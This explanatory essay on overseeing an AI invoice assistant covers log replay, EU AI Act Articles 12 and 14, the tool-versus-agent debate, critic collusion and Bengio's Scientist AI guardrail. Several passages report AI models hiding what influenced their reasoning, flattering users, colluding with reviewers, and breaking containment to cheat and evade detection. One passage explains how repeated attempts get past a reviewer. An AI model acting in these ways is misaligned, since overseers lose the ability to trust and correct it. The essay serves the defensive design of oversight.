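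Sterling's notation explains why this can work even though models are unpredictable. Let e be the program, s₀ the state at the start, and ω the list of everything that arrived from outside, including each reply from the model and each result from a tool. Then

run = F(e, s₀, ω),

and the same three inputs always give the same run. The randomness is all in ω, so a host that records ω can repeat the run exactly.

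In the test by Chen and colleagues, replay rebuilt the complete state at all 156 checkpoints without calling a model. The test used scripted characters. The log leaves out fixed settings, separate text logs, and the internal state of models and random number generators. The researchers also say that replay tests only whether the record is consistent. If the host recorded a wrong result, replay would reproduce it.

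Their experiments also show why a log has to preserve the order of requests. The researchers gave six characters the same moves in all 720 possible orders. When the software carried out the moves one by one, the same set could produce up to six different arrangements. Where random draws settled a conflict, the software stored the draws so that a replay could reuse them. Records made for other purposes are less reliable. From 30 archived runs with real language models, the researchers could reconstruct 971 of 1,080 time steps. In the other 109, the reconstruction didn't match what the agents had observed.

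Replay becomes much less certain once the programmer changes something in the model's input. In the corrected run, the host accepts the €900 draft, but the recorded conversation continues with the model's response to a refusal. To find out what the assistant would have done next, the programmer has to call the model again. Its output may differ even with identical input, because the model samples words partly at random or the provider has updated it.

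Outside services change too. A replay that called `search_mail` again would find emails that arrived after the original run, and one that sent a payment order could move real money. The replay therefore has to take the results of these calls from the log and must never contact the bank.

### The reason for a request

The log shows that the conversation contained an answer about email 3391 when the assistant requested the change, but not that the email caused the request. More broadly, Errico points out that the same action can be harmless or malicious depending on why an agent took it, and that inputs and outputs alone don't reliably reveal the reason.

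Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the host can store this text if the provider supplies it. An investigator can often start from this text. If the assistant wrote "the sales manager says the old account is closed", the investigator can check whether the email says so. But a model can leave out what influenced it. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but a firm can't assume that the written reasoning is complete.

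Repeating the run with one input changed, as in the example of the competitor's price, usually gives better evidence. The programmer can restore the conversation as it was before the request and call the model many times with and without the email. If the model requests the change in 19 of 20 runs with the email and in none without it, the email very probably matters, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. This method tests only one suspected cause at a time, and it works only if the model being tested behaves like the one that ran in March.

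### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An assistant that drafts supplier payments is probably not high-risk, but one that used the same host to sort job applications probably would be.

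The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

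The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. In practice, the two articles require roughly the following.

| The Act requires | What an interface needs | What the articles leave open |
|---|---|---|
| automatic recording of relevant events | a log that the host writes itself | fields, format and protection against tampering |
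| people who can monitor the system and interpret its output | a screen that shows requests and their effects | how many harmful requests a reviewer may miss |
| the power to disregard, override or reverse an output | drafts, refusals and a way to undo changes | actions that nobody can undo |
| a "stop" button or similar procedure | a control in the host that works without the model | which state counts as safe |

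The Act says that a stopped system must halt in a safe state. This requires care even for a payment, because stopping the system after it sends the order but before it records the bank's reply would bring back the lost-reply problem. A better stop button would block new requests immediately but let the host finish recording the one in progress.

Standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a May draft of a European standard on logging, covers choosing which events to log and storing and protecting the logs. It relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act, so that a company following the European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. Neither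 standard was final in June. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a separate European draft on human oversight.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier draft of the international standard, reports that the draft calls for logging during normal operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention. Entries include errors, retries, escalations and, where privacy allows, the user's identity. The draft offers a sample data structure but doesn't prescribe a format, so two companies that follow it could produce logs in incompatible formats. This matters most when one company's agent passes a task to another's. Errico proposes common fields for identifying the people and agents behind each action, but considers maintaining a coherent audit trail between agents an unsolved problem.

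## Whether an AI system that only proposes is safe

The invoice assistant can move money only if the bookkeeper accepts its draft. Long before language models could call tools, researchers debated the same restriction for AI systems far more capable than people. Some expected it to remove most of the danger, while others replied that the system's advice could itself be dangerous.

### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend that institute. The institute hoped to design a goal so carefully that a superhuman AI could safely pursue it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 experts had checked the design, because nobody could test it before relying on it. The alternative was what Karnofsky called a tool. In slightly simplified form, a tool and an agent differ in one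 line:

```
tool:    find the action A that maximises P, given the data D
         explain A, its likely results and the alternatives

agent:   find the action A that maximises P, given the data D
         carry out A
```

Google Maps works like the first program. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it.

The argument holds only if programmers can separate finding a plan from carrying it out, the software doesn't choose its explanations for their effect on the reader, and the reader can judge the plan. The assistant's host enforces the separation, but it can't make the model's explanations honest or ensure that the bookkeeper judges the plan well. Karnofsky also treats the data set D as fixed, so a tool that needs more data should recommend collecting it. An assistant that searches the web while it works is already less restricted, because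 it collects data itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both lines of the tool's program are harder than they sound. No computer can examine every possible action, so the first line requires a search that generates promising plans, and the result depends on which plans the search can easily generate as well as on P. The search might have to include original research to solve a problem that no one has solved before.

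The second line requires a search over possible explanations. If the software picks the one it predicts will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is already choosing an action by its effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and ends their life, which meets the request by eliminating the disease at no cost.

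This objection applies to software that chooses its words by their predicted effect, not to the ordinary code that copies the old and new account numbers from the draft onto the bookkeeper's screen. But a fixed screen is enough only for simple changes. If the assistant proposed a new purchasing strategy, the bookkeeper would need a summary, and the model would usually write it.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may be to run the AI as an agent, because the AI is one of the most effective resources its owner has. The owner can refuse, but may then have to settle for a less effective plan.

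### The pressure to remove the person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen expects owners to stop refusing to let AI systems act without review, because review takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. Suppose an assistant takes two minutes to draft a payment and a bookkeeper takes two minutes to review it. Dropping the review would make the process twice as fast. If a later model writes the draft in ten seconds, dropping the review would make the process 13 times as fast.

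The person reviewing the proposals may also stop improving the results. In chess, people who teamed up with programs once played better than the programs alone by choosing among their suggested moves. According to Gwern, from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games between these teams.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to compute. An agent can always refrain from acting, so if T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A the larger set open to an agent,

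best score in A ≥ best score in T.

The inequality is correct, but it concerns only the score. If the score leaves out something people care about, the larger set contains more ways to score well while doing harm. Gwern's argument also assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, although Gwern points out that this taught them to imitate agents.

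Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that competition will transfer fast decisions to machines, such as those in financial trading and missile defence, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them without much delay. Claude Code fits this pattern so far, since software reviews single commands by default while users still reject many plans for whole tasks. Drexler's argument shows that a firm could have people make its strategic choices with little delay. It is less convincing as a prediction that firms will do so, since *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) observes that AI companies build agents because their customers want them.

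### Drexler's division of the work

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) divides a large task among several roles. The firm's version might look like this.

| Role | Who fills it in general | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| propose several plans | generative models, most of whose output nobody uses | the assistant |
| assess the plans | a varied group of independent critics | one or more reviewing models |
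| choose a plan | people | the bookkeeper |
| carry it out | systems with a fixed task, budget and deadline | the part of the host that commits drafts |

This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the system that searches for a plan is no longer the only influence on how people see it. The model also does not require weak AI systems. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that arbitrarily capable systems could fill any or all of them.

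One objection is that all the danger may then lie in the first role. A system that can plan the development of a new drug might also write a plan that serves some other purpose and get the reviewing systems to go along with it. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile, because a single reviewing system that doesn't join in can expose the plan. It also becomes harder when there are more systems, when their training and roles differ more, and when each handles one problem at a time without remembering earlier ones.

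Drexler thinks developers would choose this design anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers. But the opposite choice has commercial advantages. A firm may find it simpler to buy every role from one provider, and an agent that remembers last month's invoices is more useful than one that starts afresh. Drexler also identifies a way to make collusion difficult but doesn't measure how difficult it would be.

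### When the proposal itself has an effect

A draft in the queue does nothing to the supplier register, but its text affects the bookkeeper. Suppose a model recommends that the firm change suppliers, which would save €500. Let v be the value if the firm follows the advice, p(m) the chance that it does after reading message m, and zero the value if it doesn't. An adviser that developers optimise for results gets the score

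p(m) · v.

If following the advice is worth v = €500, a sober message with a 40% chance of acceptance scores €200 and an exaggerated one with a 90% chance scores €450, so training favours exaggeration. Drexler proposes to optimise instead for the result given that the client follows the advice. Both messages then score €500, and the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

It gains nothing by being sober either, so another part of the training has to make the message honest. The method also assumes that a message changes the world only through the client's decision, which is false for the patient in Yudkowsky's example. Developers have to estimate v, and if they use the results of clients who accepted earlier advice, they will overrate a message that appeals mainly to clients who would have done well anyway.

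Competition for users can also undo the remedy. Drexler warns that the most appealing adviser may win over the most useful one. Similarly, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train current assistants to please, which gives the assistants a stake in the consequences of their answers and leads to flattery.

An independent assessor can help if it judges the draft without reading the model's argument for it, as Claude Code's automatic reviewer does. The assessor then needs another source for the facts in that argument. The bookkeeper should read the assessor's verdict before the model's summary.

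### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could judge the plans of a system much more capable than they are. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted just by reading the sequence.

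Some proposals, such as proofs in Lean, are far easier to check than to find. People can test others on a small scale first. For example, a laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells before any patient receives it. This assumes that the small test will reveal any fault, but it would miss a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

Where no such test exists, Drexler's critics have to compensate for the person's lack of skill, and adding critics works only if they make different mistakes. Let c be the share of bad proposals that all of them miss for a common reason, such as a false statement in the text they all learned from. Let r be each critic's miss rate on the remaining bad proposals, where their errors are independent. Then k critics all miss a bad proposal with probability

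c + (1 − c) · rᵏ.

In the table, each critic misses 10% of bad proposals.

| Critics | All miss it, no shared errors | All miss it, c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the critics share a blind spot, the third is almost useless, and a hundredth would be too. Critics can share a blind spot without colluding, so preventing collusion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Even people and models seem to share some errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. A firm that tests its reviewers with false drafts should therefore record which drafts each one misses, because separate miss rates don't show how much the misses overlap.

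Critics can also reduce the number of proposals that reach a person, and in Drexler's model most plans never reach one. This lets the bookkeeper concentrate on the difficult proposals, but if the critics rank a bad plan first, the bookkeeper receives it with their recommendation.

### Small changes that add up

In March, an email under Harrow Paper's name gives a new phone number, and the bookkeeper accepts the change as routine. In April, another email gives a new bank account. The bookkeeper calls the number in the register to check the change, and the thief answers. Each draft looks reasonable by itself, but together they send the firm's money to a thief, which nobody approved.

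A tool that only proposes can cause harm that no one intends. Gwern points out that route planners, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, can make traffic worse when many drivers follow them. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. One has a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other has a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow one takes a minute for every 100 drivers on it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the trip takes 65 minutes.

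Now a short cut that takes no time to drive opens between the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so the planner correctly tells each driver to use both. With all 4,000 drivers on them, the trip takes 80 minutes, and a driver who returned to an old route would need 85. This is an example of Braess's paradox, because every suggestion was the best one for the driver who accepted it, but everyone's trip takes 15 minutes longer than before.

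Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total change. If every change moves the state by at most δ, n changes can move it by up to nδ. The firm's limit of €10,000 a day still allows €200,000 of drafts in 20 working days. The firm therefore needs limits on the total and on the rate, and someone should regularly compare the whole register with last month's copy instead of checking only the latest change. Small steps do give people time to notice a problem and reverse it.

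These measures work only if the harm appears in something the firm counts and somebody notices it while the changes can still be reversed. A limit on amounts would not catch the false phone number. A rule against confirming an account by calling a number changed in the past 60 days would catch it, but the firm would have that rule only if someone had foreseen how the two changes could combine.

### A misled model and a model with its own aims

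A thief's email can mislead a model that is doing its assigned task. A model might also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Either could lead to the same bad draft, but the firm's protections don't work equally well against both.

| Protection | Model misled by outside text | Model with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| `propose_payment` has no field for a bank account | holds | holds |
| drafts may not exceed €10,000 a day | holds | holds |
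| labels record where data came from | hold if the labels, the request and the tools are trustworthy | cover only the influence of outside data |
| the model plans before it reads | outside text can't add calls to the plan | the model writes the plan |
| a reviewer has a low measured miss rate | useful if the test resembled real attacks | may be far too optimistic |

If the model has read only trusted text, any account number it invents is labelled trusted, regardless of why the model invented it. The proofs about labels are still correct, but they cover only strangers' influence on the model.

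A miss rate is an average over the proposals in a test. A model pursuing a particular result may search for gaps in an interface, so its proposals are not a random sample. Repetition alone also raises the risk. If a reviewer passes 1% of bad proposals and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 3% after three attempts and 63% after 100. The chance rises in the same way when an honest agent keeps rewording a refused request. A limit on refusals, like Claude Code's, therefore helps in both cases. A narrow set of operations also leaves fewer gaps to find than a shell does.

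After recent incidents, a firm can't assume that outside text is the only thing that could make its assistant act against its interests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. People had given these agents their tasks, but nobody wanted them done that way. Bengio also describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

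### A predictor as a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues had proposed a different kind of assessor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely each action proposed by an agent is to cause harm. If a is the action, x the available information and τ the risk that people accept, the guardrail blocks or replaces the action when

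P(harm | a, x) > τ.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main theoretical result so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues formally that a disinterested predictor could forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself.

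The argument depends on two features of the training. First, the training data separate facts from acts of communication. The predictor would treat a sentence like "our bank account has changed" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would have to explain why. It would likewise have to explain a stated goal, not adopt it. Second, training rewards the predictor for approaching the correct probabilities given the data, and never for what happens after people use a prediction, so it has no incentive to make its forecasts come true. Any ability to act has to come from separate software with its own restrictions.

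This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about explanations more directly than a promise to display plans does, since training would no longer select answers for their effect on the reader. It may also lead the guardrail to make different errors from an agent trained to complete tasks. But the guardrail and the agent would still learn from human writing, so a falsehood common in that writing could mislead both.

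LawZero limits the claim to one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument rests on assumptions, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or occasional unintentional mistakes. It also doesn't rule out someone making the predictor part of an agent. The 2025 paper describes it as unclear whether a guardrail could guarantee safety if the agent behind it hides its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require restrictions on the agent's design. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the guardrail as something researchers were building.

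A calculation with invented numbers shows what even an ideal guardrail would need from the host. Suppose 2% of emails about a new bank account come from thieves, and the firm sets τ at 1%. The guardrail blocks the change. The bookkeeper then calls the supplier, and somebody confirms the new account, which happens in 98% of honest cases and 1% of fraudulent ones. The probability of fraud falls to

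0.02 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 0.02%,

and the guardrail lets the change through. But if the phone number in the register came from the thief's email in March, the thief will confirm the account almost every time. The 0.01 becomes nearly 1, the probability stays at about 2%, and the guardrail should block the change. It can do so only if the host's record of the March change is part of x.
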